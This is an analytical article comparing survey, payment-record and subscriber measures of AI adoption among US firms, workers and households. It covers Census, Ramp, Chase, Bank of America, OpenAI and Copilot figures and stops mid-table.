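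Frequency matters far more, since only 12% had used it every day of the previous week. The North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) reports a similar range from Gallup's autumn 2025 survey of more than 22,000 workers. About 12% used AI daily, roughly a quarter at least a few times a week, and nearly half at least a few times a year. The adoption rate in this survey is therefore about four times as high when it includes everyone who used AI at least a few times a year as when it includes only daily users.

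Surveys of workers sometimes disagree too. In a Federal Reserve survey of households in 2025, one in four workers said they had used generative AI on the job in the previous month, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. That is lower than the weekly rate in the Real-Time Population Survey, even though a month gives people more time to use AI. The difference must therefore come from the wording, the sample or the date of the survey.

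How much use respondents think counts is harder to determine. The Census Bureau originally worded its question narrowly to capture significant use, and Allen suggests that respondents may still have substantial use in mind after the change of wording. But the Bureau replaced its entire sample in July 2025 and changed the wording in November, after a shutdown had cancelled three rounds of the survey, so most firms in the new sample could have seen the old wording only once. More likely, the person filling in an official form about the business does not think a colleague's occasional chatbot query belongs there.

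McKinsey's "regular use" category includes organisations at very different stages of adoption. Among respondents whose organisations use AI, 22% describe them as experimenting with it, 34% as piloting it and 44% as scaling it across the enterprise. If only the last group counted, McKinsey's rate would fall from 89% to about 39%. McKinsey has also changed its definition over the years, so its long-run chart contains several series breaks. In 2017 it counted only organisations that used AI in a core part of the business or at scale.

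McKinsey's focus on large organisations does not by itself explain its high rate. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% in the winter of 2025–26 among very large American firms in information, professional services and finance, where use is most common. McKinsey's rate half a year later was 29 to 39 percentage points higher, even though its survey covered a much broader group of industries. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to the Census Bureau's: adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI not very intensively or not at all.

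### Who answers, and what they know or admit

The person who answers for a firm may not know whether it uses AI. In the last four BTOS surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents chose "do not know". If all of their firms used AI, the Census rate would rise from 18% to about 29%, still far below the executives' rate. Yotzov and colleagues argue that senior executives are better informed than typical BTOS respondents, and more trustworthy than the paid online panel they attribute to McKinsey. But executives' broader view of the firm also makes it easier for them to report AI use in a distant department, and the firm then counts as a user however few people there use the tool.

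Some employees use AI without their managers knowing or approving. Gene Walinski, a Home Depot store associate whom the North State Journal interviewed, consults an AI assistant on a personal phone roughly every hour to answer customers' questions about supplies. A survey of workers would count such an employee as an AI user. If an employee of a small shop did the same, the owner could truthfully tell the Census Bureau that, as far as they knew, the business did not use AI.

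Allen doubts that unsanctioned use is still a major cause of the disagreement, because executives themselves now report such high rates of AI use. This is a good reason to think that executives are not missing much, but it is a weaker argument about the BTOS, where firms report too little AI use to account for all the workers who say they use it. Unsanctioned use could explain part of that shortfall, and so could managers who know that workers use a chatbot but do not count it as the firm's use.

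Respondents may also give the answer they think they ought to give. Allen suspects that this bias has reversed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about security, and employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. More recently, senior leaders have come under pressure to present AI as a way to raise efficiency, which could inflate adoption figures in surveys of executives.

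There is some indirect evidence that executives overstate how much their firms use AI. American executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over three years, while American employees expected 0.9%. The executives may be exaggerating, or they may know about plans that their staff have not heard of. Either way, a difference in forecasts cannot show how many executives overstate current use.

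Nobody can yet say how much of the remaining gap comes from the question and how much from the respondent, because the Census Bureau and Atlanta Fed surveys differ in both. The Atlanta Fed could find out by giving half of its executives the Census question and the other half its usual list. Any difference between the halves would come from the question. If the executives given the Census question still reported far more use than the Census Bureau finds at firms of the same size, the cause would be who responds or what kind of firm joins the panel.

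### Which rate answers which question

Allen recommends the BTOS for the share of businesses that have adopted AI and the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI. The Atlanta Fed's rate is an upper bound on the share of workers who have access to AI tools through their employers. McKinsey's survey is better suited to measuring whether large organisations use AI at all and how far they have got with it.

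The BTOS has by far the largest sample of firms, and its mix of firm sizes is the closest to the actual one. That makes it the best source for comparing firms and for tracking changes while the question wording stays the same, but its estimate of the share of firms using AI is less certain. If the executives are right about language models, the true share could be twice the published one, and correspondingly fewer firms would be left to adopt AI.

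The apparent room for growth depends heavily on which adoption rate you use. The table shows how many times larger each rate would become if it rose to 100%. Few technologies reach 100%, so these multiples are maximums.

| Rate | Level | Largest possible multiple |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers using generative AI daily | 12% | 8.3 |
| Firms using AI, BTOS | 18% | 5.6 |
| Workers using generative AI at all | 41% | 2.4 |
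| Workforce at firms using language models | 54% | 1.9 |
| Workforce at firms using any AI | 78% | 1.3 |
| McKinsey respondents' organisations | 89% | 1.1 |

An investor can accurately quote 18% to argue that the market is young, and a consultant can accurately quote 89% to warn a client about falling behind. The firm-weighted rate is a particularly poor guide for a company that sells seats, because winning a bakery with four employees moves it as much as winning a bank with 40,000. The worker rate tracks the number of potential seats more closely, although it includes people who use free tools.

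The rates also suggest different sources of new users. In November 2025, 59% of workers did not use generative AI for their jobs. If everyone who did use it worked at a firm that reported using AI, the Atlanta Fed's 78% rate would mean that 37 of those 59 percentage points were workers at firms that already use AI. A seller could then grow a great deal without winning any new firms. Under the same assumption, the 54% rate for language models alone would mean that 13 points were at firms that have the technology and 46 were at firms that do not. The second split is more relevant to a chatbot company, and it makes growth depend much more on persuading firms that don't yet use language models.

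## What do payment records show that surveys miss?

Payment records show what firms buy, so they don't depend on what survey respondents know or think counts as using AI. When the Census Bureau tested its old question about using AI in production in interviews, some people answered no and then described using AI in hiring, accounting or project management. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes those interviews to support the company's own payment-based measure, the Ramp AI Index.

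In September 2026, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, while 24.6% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. The share of firms using AI should be higher than the share paying for it, because many firms use AI without paying and few would pay without using it. Either the Census Bureau misses more than half of the users, or Ramp's customers are more likely to use AI than other firms, or both are partly true.

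### How Ramp builds its index

Ramp provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it has a record of what its customers buy through it. It launched the index in April 2025 with data from more than 30,000 American businesses (Ramp, 2025). Its software uses merchant names and line items on receipts and bills to find payments for AI, such as chatbot subscriptions or tokens. A business counts as an adopter in any month it makes at least one such payment, and the index is the share of businesses that are adopters that month.

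Each firm counts once, as in the published Census rate, so a firm with a single $20 subscription counts as much as one that spends millions. Taken literally, the rule would also count a firm that prepays for a year only in the month it pays, unless Ramp uses its contract data to spread the payment over the year.

Ramp headlined its December 10, 2025 letter *Business AI adoption flatlines* because the rate had stayed at 45% in November. The Economist had pointed to the same plateau two weeks earlier. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, declined to call it the end of a bubble and expected growth to resume if the models improved or if other firms copied the best uses that early adopters had found. The rate rose by 1.6 points the next month. It passed 50% in the spring (VentureBeat, 2026) and was 56.8% in October, the latest month available (Kharazian, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, 2026).

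The table compares these rates with the Census rate for a survey period in or near the same month. The March and July Census figures come from Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* and *2026 Summer Business Spending Report*, which print them next to Ramp's own.

| Month | Ramp customers paying for AI | Firms using AI, BTOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | 45% | 17.3% |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | 18.9% |
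| April 2026 | 50.6% | 19.8% |
| July 2026 | 55.7% | 21.6% |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | 24.6% |
| October 2026 | 56.8% | 25.0% |

Both adoption rates rose over the year, by about 12 percentage points in Ramp's data and 8 in the Census survey. The timing differed more, as Ramp's rate barely moved between July and September, while the Census rate rose by three points.

### Changes of method and sample

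Ramp has revised its method several times, and small movements in the index are often no larger than the revisions. In mid-2025, the company reported the index's first fall, from 42.5% in May to 42% in June. A month later, in *Business AI adoption grew 2% in July*, Kharazian (2025) put June's rate at 41.3% and said an updated model had made the decline smaller. In November 2025, Ramp began capturing more purchases of Google's models, which raised Google's share of customers from 1–2% to about 4%.

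The largest revision came in June 2026. Ramp had put OpenAI's rate at 32.3% of businesses in April, but the June release gave 39.5% and described this as a fall of 0.1 points, so almost all of the seven-point difference is due to a break in the series. VentureBeat had reported that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, by 34.4% to 32.3%. If the monthly changes in the June release use the revised series for both months, the revised April rates were 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI, and OpenAI would have stayed ahead for another month.

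Ramp's revision seems to have changed the overall rate less. Ramp says the rate in September 2026 was 12.1 points higher than a year earlier, which implies 43.8% for September 2025, compared with the 43.9% implied by the original releases. Presumably most of the OpenAI payments Ramp had missed came from firms it already counted because they bought some other AI product.

The sample has also grown from over 30,000 businesses to over 85,000, which can change the rate even if no firm changes its behaviour. If 55% of 70,000 customers pay for AI and Ramp then signs up 15,000 more, 65% of whom already pay, the rate rises to 56.8%.

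### What payments miss

Besides free tools and employees' personal accounts, Ramp's records miss AI built into software a firm already has. In 2025 Google began including its Gemini chatbot in its Workspace office software by default, and slightly raised the price of the whole package. A firm that uses Gemini this way pays for it indirectly, but it isn't a separate charge on the bill. This gap may narrow, since 14% of traditional software suppliers on Ramp billed separately for an AI feature in the year to July 2026, up from 8% a year earlier.

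Payment records also miss purchases made through other banks and cards. Chase's *Profitability rises, payroll growth steadies, and AI usage expands* (2026) gives an idea of how much all these omissions could matter. In July 2026 the bank surveyed about 700 small-business owners, including some who banked elsewhere. Of all those surveyed, 83% said they used AI in their business, including features inside other software, and 44% said they used it daily. In the same month, about 16% of Chase's small-business customers paid for an AI tool with a Chase business card, and most of those spent no more than $50. The 67-point gap between use and payment is hard to explain without many free users, though it can't be used to count them because the two groups are different.

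Payments can also overstate use. As Benaich points out, a company can pay for a subscription that its staff rarely use, and Ramp would count that subscription every month until the company cancelled it.

### How unusual Ramp's customers are

Ramp accepts as "a fair criticism" that its customers may be keener on AI than other firms. It replies that its index may still be too low because it misses free tools and personal accounts. The two errors would roughly cancel out if they were of similar size.

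Firm size explains little of the gap between Ramp's adoption rate and the Census rate. In September 2026, 50.0% of Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI, compared with 62.5% of those with 25 to 99 and 65.7% of larger ones. Reweighting these groups to match the national mix would still give an average of at least 50%. Industry explains little of the gap either. Accommodation and food services had the lowest rate of the sectors Ramp publishes, at 33.0%, which is still above the Census rate for the whole economy.

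So most of the difference is between firms of the same size in the same industry. Start-ups are probably one reason, since 80% of Ramp's venture-backed customers pay for AI. Delaware, where many start-ups register, has the highest rate of any state at 73.0%, ahead of California at 65.5%.

Chase's card data are a better comparison than surveys because they also record payments, so they don't depend on how people interpret a question. In July 2026, 49.5% of small businesses on Ramp paid for AI, about three times the 16% at Chase. Some of the difference arises because Ramp also processes bills and bank transfers, while Chase counted only payments on its own cards. Chase also left out businesses with less than two years of account history, which may be among the most likely to pay for AI. Still, the size of the gap suggests that much of Ramp's high rate comes from the kinds of businesses that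 use it.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites the index as evidence that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI in September, but the index supports that claim only for businesses on Ramp.

### Was adoption nearing 100%?

On June 9, 2026, Ramp shifted the focus of its index from how many businesses use AI to how intensively they use it, measured for instance by spending per employee. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) explained that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". If this were right, low adoption would no longer be a reason to expect growth, since hardly any non-users would remain.

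Ramp's own index did not support the statement about 100%. Ramp had published a rate of 50.6% a month earlier, and its summer report repeated the statement one page before a chart that ended at 55.7%. If adoption among Ramp's customers kept growing at its pace in the year to September 2026, it would reach 100% in the first half of 2030. This assumes that the last firms would adopt as readily as the earlier ones.

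The Census rate is much further from 100%. It stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May, and the rate among the largest firms was only about 41% by early October. At its recent pace, the national rate would take about nine more years to rise from 24.6% to 100%.

Ramp's statement is more defensible if "using" includes any free or built-in tool. The 83% of owners in Chase's survey and McKinsey's 89% are at least close to what it claims. But Ramp does not measure use in that broad sense, and an AI company cannot book revenue from it. Tracking intensity was still sensible, because a yes-or-no measure does not distinguish a trial subscription from a company-wide rollout.

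### Ever paid and still paying

The largest study of payments by small businesses defines adoption differently. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) followed 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts from 2019 to 2025 and searched their transactions for more than 500 AI tools. It counts a firm as an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, even if it cancelled after a month, and as a user in any period in which it pays.

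By this cumulative measure, adoption rose from 1.7% in January 2019 to 5.2% in January 2023 and 17.7% in December 2025. The measure still counts firms that have since cancelled.

| Year | Firms that start paying | Firms that cancel | Ever paid | Paying at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 8 |

The ever-paid rate rises every year, even though the number of paying customers falls by a third in the last year. For a fixed group of firms, this rate cannot fall. It also makes the 75 firms that have never paid look like the only potential customers left, although 17 others have paid for AI and stopped. Those 17 may be harder to sell to than firms that have never paid, or easier if the product has improved since they stopped.

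In 2025, 12.03% of the firms paid for generative AI at least once. The share that paid for AI of any kind that year must lie roughly between that figure and 17.7%, the share that had ever paid, so at most about a third of the firms that had ever paid bought nothing in 2025. Only 30.8% of those paying for generative AI made at least 12 payments that year, which is about 3.7% of all the firms. Counting only these firms would understate the number of current customers, because a firm that signed up in July, or paid once for the whole year, would usually make fewer than 12 payments without having cancelled.

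JPMorganChase also divides each year's users into consistent and sporadic ones. Consistent users paid in at least half of the months or were among the top tenth by spending. They made up about 55% of users in 2023, when many firms were trying out the new chatbots, and about 63% in 2025. This is reasonable evidence that paying for AI has become more of a habit.

Newer firms start paying for AI sooner. Of the firms that began business in 2025, 10% had paid for AI within six months, whereas those from 2019 took 77 months to reach 10%. This measure is also cumulative, so it shows how quickly firms try AI but not how long they keep paying. Recent adopters also tend to start small. Median spending among paying firms fell from almost $80 a month in 2022 to about $28 in 2025, mainly because new adopters bought subscriptions at $20 to $30. Among firms that had adopted in 2019, the median rose from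 about $50 to $90.

JPMorganChase's 17.7% is the share of firms that have ever paid for AI, while the Census rate of 17.8% for the same period is the share that used AI in the past two weeks. The bank calls the two figures comparable, but their match is a coincidence. Its data also include businesses without employees, which the Census survey excludes. Of those businesses, 15.3% had paid for AI at some point, compared with 26.1% of employers.

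### Cancelling, switching and adding a second supplier

Ramp's payment records measure cancellations directly. According to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each lose about 4% of their paying business customers every month. If that rate applied equally to every customer, about 39% would leave within a year. The true figure for established customers is probably lower, because customers who are only trying a product tend to cancel early.

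Many customers can therefore leave and join while the adoption rate stays steady. OpenAI's rate fell from 36.8% in December 2025 to 35.9% in January 2026. Cancellations at 4% would have lowered it by about 1.5 points, so new or returning customers must have added about 0.6 points.

A company that cancels one AI subscription may still be using AI. During the dip of mid-2025, The Information reported that more companies were cancelling chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT, while their spending on direct access to models for their own software kept rising. Some may have moved to the free versions or to the chatbots that Google and Microsoft bundle with office software. In the index, these companies would look the same as ones that had stopped using AI, and OpenAI would lose the same revenue in either case.

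Ramp also concluded that Anthropic was not growing by taking OpenAI's customers, because OpenAI's cancellation rate was no higher than Anthropic's and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. The overlap is the stronger evidence, since cancellation rates do not show where departing customers went, but it covers all of Anthropic's customers and not just the new ones. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI by February 2026, according to VentureBeat.

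Paying both Anthropic and OpenAI has become common. In January 2026, 16% of Ramp's customers did so, twice the share of a year earlier. In October, 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% paid both. Part of the increase since January comes from the June change of method, which raised the measured share of customers paying each supplier.

These second subscriptions were a large source of new customers for Anthropic. Its adoption rate rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026, while the overall rate rose by about nine. Assuming few firms gave up AI altogether, about 13 points of Anthropic's gain came from businesses that were already paying another provider, even if every firm new to AI chose Anthropic.

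## How many people use AI, and how many households pay for it?

About half of American adults use AI, but bank records suggest that only 2% or 3% of households pay for it. Anyone who sees low adoption as room for growth would find this gap even more promising than the one among firms, because free users are already in the habit of using AI and a seller would only have to start charging them.

### Counting the people who use AI

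Pew Research Center (2026) asks adults whether they use AI chatbots, and how often. The research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ask whether people used an AI service in the past week. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes the method. The Census Bureau asks about the whole household, and USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports the answers.

| Survey | Dates | What counts | Share |
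| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, 5,119 adults | February 17–23, 2026 | Uses AI chatbots | 49% |
| Pew, same adults | February 17–23, 2026 | Uses them at least about once a day | 24% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos, 2,021 adults | March 3–5, 2026 | Used an AI service in the past week | 50% |
| Census household survey | June 16–25, 2025 | Someone in the household used AI in the past two months | 57% |

The 57% is the share of Americans who live in a household with an AI user, although USAFacts introduces it as the share who have used AI themselves. If one in three adults used AI and partners' habits were unrelated, 44% of two-adult households would have no user (two thirds times two thirds), and 56% would have at least one. Partners' habits are probably related, which would lower the 56%, but a household can also count because a child uses AI. Well under half of individuals could therefore have been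 using AI in mid-2025.

Adoption rates also depend on the period over which a survey counts use. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of 1,090 adults, of whom 21% used AI for personal activities daily, 37% at least weekly and about 62% at least occasionally. An "ever used" rate also includes people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026) shows a rise from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, but the last figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the question changed. Until 2025 Pew asked "Have you ever used ChatGPT?", and only of people who had heard of it. In 2026 it asked about other chatbots too.

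The past-week rate of 50% in Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) is slightly above Pew's 49% for any use, though it should be lower. Different definitions may explain this. Epoch AI's list of services includes Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI and others built into products people already have, and someone who uses one of these may not think of it as a chatbot. Epoch AI also asked a follow-up question about how people had reached a service, in case they claimed one they hadn't really used.

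Several polls show use growing quickly. Edison Research at SSRS (2026) found that weekly use rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May, which would mean about 35 million new weekly users in three months. Epoch AI and Ipsos found that near-daily use rose from 8% in March to 19% in July, when Ipsos (2026) surveyed 1,747 adults. The growth is credible, but the levels depend heavily on the question asked. For example, Pew found 24% of adults using chatbots daily only two weeks before the Epoch AI and Ipsos poll put near-daily use at 8%.

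Epoch AI surveyed another 2,015 adults on October 9–11 and plans to repeat the poll every month. It changed "past week" to "past 7 days" and made "5 or more days" the highest answer option, so comparisons with the March and July polls are unreliable.

### Where the 3% comes from

Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026), an NPR story, reported that only about 3% of households were paying for AI in February. That figure comes from Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) and covers only Bank of America's own customers. The bank searches their card payments and bank transfers for the names of AI merchants.

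Like Chase's records of small firms, these records miss payments made through other banks. A subscription bought through a phone's app store usually appears as a payment to Apple or Google, and the bank leaves out corporate cards. These omissions all lower the rate. The bank's broad definition of AI services raises the rate, because it includes AI features in other digital tools as well as chatbots.

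In the report, the amount the median paying household spent rose 10.4%, to $20, and the number of paying households was 38% above its 2024 average. NPR appears to have misread the spending increase when it said that 10% more households were paying than a year earlier.

PNC, another large bank, puts the share of households that pay for generative AI even lower, at about 2%, up roughly 155% in a year, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) reports that spending on these subscriptions had grown 150%. If the two growth rates cover about the same period, spending per paying household hardly changed, and nearly all the growth in spending came from new customers.

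PNC calls the subscriptions "stickier" because they last seven months on average. That average is hard to interpret because the market is growing so fast that many subscribers joined too recently to have stayed longer. If it covered only subscriptions that had already ended, about one subscriber in seven would be cancelling each month.

The bank figures look too low compared with OpenAI's. The United States has roughly 135 million households, so 3% is about four million. In the same month, OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers worldwide. If a fifth of them were American and each lived in a different household, about 7% of American households would have a subscription. The bank records probably miss a large share of payments, since otherwise fewer than a tenth of OpenAI's subscribers would be American.

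Even so, the rate is low compared with what some forecasts require. Bank of America's analysts think the American consumer market could reach $75 billion a year. PNC says about 25% of consumers pay for streaming. If 25% of households paid $20 a month for AI, revenue would be about $8 billion a year, and if every household did, it would be about $32 billion. To reach $75 billion, every household would have to spend about $46 a month, or much of the revenue would have to come from sources other than ordinary subscriptions.

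Bank of America Institute's more recent *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) reports that spending on "reading and information" subscriptions rose 61% among the bank's youngest adult customers in the year to July. The category includes newspapers, magazines and audiobooks as well as AI, so we can't tell from it how many households pay for AI.

### What share of ChatGPT's users pay

By OpenAI's own counts, about 35 million people paid for ChatGPT in July 2025, or roughly 5% of weekly users (Reuters, *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030, The Information Reports*, 2025). In December 2026, more than 100 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users paid, or roughly 8% (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026).

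| Date | Weekly users | Payers | Who counts as a payer | Share paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | about 700 million | 35 million | Plus and Pro subscribers | 5% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 50 million | Consumers | 5.6% |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 59 million | Consumers and business users | 6.6% |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | 100 million | Consumers and business users | 8.3% |

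The number of ChatGPT payers rose by about 70% between February and December, if the February total includes the nine million business users OpenAI reported that month. The number appears to double without them because the February count of 50 million covered only consumers, as Kowalski (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paid Plans*. In August, the Chinese technology account 数码速览 (2026), in *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗*, mistakenly calculated a rate of 5% by dividing February's subscribers by August's users.

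The share paying has risen, but revenue may not grow in proportion to the number of subscribers. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that OpenAI expected a cheaper plan with ads to attract new users but also lead tens of millions of subscribers to downgrade. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month, for a total of $1 billion. If 20 million of them move to the $8 plan and another 50 million people join it, the company has twice as many subscribers but only 16% more subscription revenue. OpenAI's subscriber count in December was still below 122 million, even including business plans.

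Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told NPR that the number of paying users could quadruple from 50 million but that they would always be a minority. OpenAI's earlier projection for 2030 was similar, at 220 million paying users, or 8.5% of a projected 2.6 billion weekly users.

The share of people who pay for AI is a poor guide to how many potential customers remain, because some people who don't pay use shared, employer-paid or bundled plans. For example, in a group of ten people who use AI every week, one might pay for a plan and share it with a partner in the group, two might use plans their employers buy, one might get AI as part of a phone contract, and five might use free versions. Only one of the ten pays, but five have paid access. Counting the other nine as potential customers would include four who already use a paid plan and have little reason to buy another.

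In the March poll, about a third of people who used AI for work relied on a service from their employer, while half relied on personal or free access. OpenAI's December count includes business plans, but Bank of America's household rate leaves out anything an employer pays for with a corporate card. Greg Portell of the consulting firm Kearney told NPR that people are tired of subscriptions and that companies may bundle AI into subscriptions people already have, such as Amazon Prime. In that case, the number of people using a paid service could rise sharply while the number of separate AI subscriptions fell.

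Some people buy several subscriptions. Kirby Plessas, whom NPR interviewed, pays $40 a month for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and expects to add Claude. Plessas appears as one household in bank data but as two customers in the companies' combined subscriber counts, and would appear as three after adding Claude.

### The chart in which 84% of humanity has never used AI

In February 2026, a chart by Damian Player, head of the company Agent Integrator, spread widely online. *The 0.04%* (Hepburn, 2026) describes it as 2,500 dots, each representing 3.2 million people. Grey dots, for people who have never used AI, make up 84% of the chart. Another 16% represent users of free chatbots, 0.3% represent people who pay for AI, and 0.04% represent people who use AI coding tools.

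Many people read it as a reason to invest in AI. *Only ~15–25M (~0.3%) pay for AI* (Nguyen, 2026) called AI "a market of under-penetration", and the newsletter 100 School recorded reactions such as "We're so early". Friar's message at OpenAI was similar.

The number of payers was already out of date when the chart appeared. The range of 15 to 25 million fits an older OpenAI count of 20 million, which Fortune (2025) was still quoting in October 2025. By February 2026, ChatGPT alone had 59 million paying consumers and business users, or 0.7% of the world's population. In December the figure was 1.2%, four times the share in the chart. Swipe File's *AI Adoption Around the World Dot Chart* (2026) was still presenting the chart to marketers in August as a picture of where their audience was.

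The 84% figure also doesn't distinguish people who have never used AI from those who tried it and stopped. It comes from subtracting 1.3 billion users from a world population of 8.1 billion, which leaves 6.8 billion people.

The larger problem is the denominator, which includes newborn babies. Seel objects in *They Do Not Know What's Coming* that it also includes more than two billion people who have no internet. People in China use Chinese chatbots, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so they are potential users of AI but not potential customers of OpenAI. The table applies these exclusions to ChatGPT's December figures. It uses round numbers and assumes that two billion people are under 15, that 1.5 billion people aged 15 or over are offline, and that China has a billion internet users aged 15 or over.

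| Population | People | Use ChatGPT weekly | Pay for ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone alive | 8.1 billion | 15% | 1.2% |
| Aged 15 or over | 6.1 billion | 20% | 1.6% |
| Aged 15 or over and online | 4.6 billion | 26% | 2.2% |
| Same, outside China | 3.6 billion | 33% | 2.8% |

If everyone alive used ChatGPT every week, it would have nearly seven times as many weekly users as it does now. If everyone in the narrowest group did, it would have three times as many. But even that group includes hundreds of millions of people for whom $20 a month, or even $8, is a lot of money.

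Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* is a better starting point. It covers people aged 15 to 64 and relies on Microsoft's records of activity on its platforms. Its estimates also have weaknesses, including limited coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China.

### Are free users unsold demand?

Some free users do become subscribers. Pam Dean, who told NPR about running out of free messages in the middle of a task, now subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude. At the time, OpenAI allowed free users ten messages every five hours with its default model before moving them to a weaker one. On August 10 the company removed the limits on free text chats, according to 数码速览. The limits were one of its most effective ways of pushing people to subscribe, so removing them suggests that OpenAI doesn't see free users mainly as future subscribers.

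People on free plans could also have paid, but so far they have not. Sekoul Krastev of the research firm Decision Lab compares AI to streaming, where growth was slow until paying became normal. But Netflix did not offer most of its films for free, whereas chatbots have free versions that may be good enough for someone who asks for a recipe twice a week. In a poll that Bank of America cites, 37% of respondents found none of the listed everyday uses of AI practical or helpful, though the polling company did not weight the responses, so the exact share means little.

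Income is another constraint. In the Census household survey, AI use rose with income, from 40% of households earning under $25,000 to 77% of those earning $150,000 or more. The households that can most easily afford a subscription are therefore already the most likely to use AI, and most of them don't pay for it.

Free users still benefit from these tools. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. Someone who would pay up to $15 a month for a chatbot but gets it free has a surplus of $15 a month. Researchers often estimate consumer surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a product for a month. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States is $172 billion a year. Divided among the 175.5 million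 weekly users that Edison counted in May, that is about $82 a month each, roughly four times the price of a typical subscription.

The $172 billion is the value that users keep after paying. Companies could turn all of it into revenue only by charging each person the most that person would pay, and they don't know what that is.

Suppose five people would pay at most $40, $25, $12, $6 and $3 a month, a total of $86. A company that must set one price earns the most at $25, where two people buy and it takes in $50. The first buyer pays $15 less than they were willing to. The other three don't buy, so the $21 of value they would have received is lost. Selling several plans at different prices can bring in more than a single price, which is a good reason to offer both an $8 and a $20 plan, but the total still falls short of $86.

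Competition further reduces what a company could charge. The Stanford estimate covers generative AI as a whole, but a company can charge only for what its own product adds over rivals' products. If OpenAI ended free access, a user who valued chatbots at $82 a month could switch to a rival's free version and might lose only a few dollars' worth of quality. Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, expects free versions to stay for now because the companies are competing for market share. People may also ask for more money to give up a tool than they could or would pay to keep it, so survey estimates of surplus can exceed what any seller could charge.

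### Earning money from free users through advertising

Advertising lets a company earn money from people who will never subscribe. OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with free users and those on its cheapest plan. By August 31, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, and tens of thousands of advertisers were buying them, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the annual rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on November 30.

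The $3 billion is an annualised figure from one of the busiest shopping periods of the year, so the $2 billion is the safer figure to use. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion weekly users who do not pay, so $2 billion comes to about $1.80 per free user per year. A subscriber on the $20-a-month plan brings in $240 a year, about 130 times as much. OpenAI does not yet show advertisements everywhere, so revenue per person must be higher where it does.

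Whether it can rise much further depends on advertisers, and early reports were mixed. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion, ad agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). Users may also resist ads. Sarah Womer, who subscribes to several AI services, told NPR that she uses Kagi, a paid search engine without ads, for product research because she worries that AI companies could favour their advertisers.

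Jeff Hancock of Stanford University raises a problem with advertising in AI assistants. Social media companies earn more when people spend longer looking at the screen, but an assistant that books a holiday in the background is useful because its owner doesn't have to look at it. There may be fewer chances to show advertisements as such assistants improve.

Free users also bring in advertising revenue, which subscription counts leave out. Between the end of August and the weeks before the holidays, OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue doubled, while its weekly users rose from just over 1 billion to about 1.2 billion. Most of the revenue increase must have come from earning more per user, as OpenAI opened its advertising service to more advertisers and countries.

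## Does paying for AI mean using it productively?

People who buy a chatbot subscription for themselves usually intend to use it. At work, a manager or IT department often buys licences for other people, so an employer can keep paying for licences that nobody uses. Even a licence that is used daily may do little to cut the employer's costs or raise its output.

For a paid AI seat to produce results, an employee has to open the tool, come back to it often and use it for more than one or two kinds of task. The employer then has to change how people work, and after that costs may fall or output may rise. If an employer bought 1,000 seats and lost half of those remaining at each of these five steps, only about 31 would lead to lower costs or higher output. The real losses can't be multiplied this way because the figures come from surveys of different people.

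### From seats bought to seats used

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It is good for studying the first step because Microsoft has disclosed both how many Copilot seats it has sold to businesses and how many Office seats it could add Copilot to. The January figures below come from *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* (Foley, 2026), and the later ones from *Microsoft* (Foley, 2026).

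| Reported in | Paid Copilot seats | Paid Microsoft 365 business seats | Share with Copilot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
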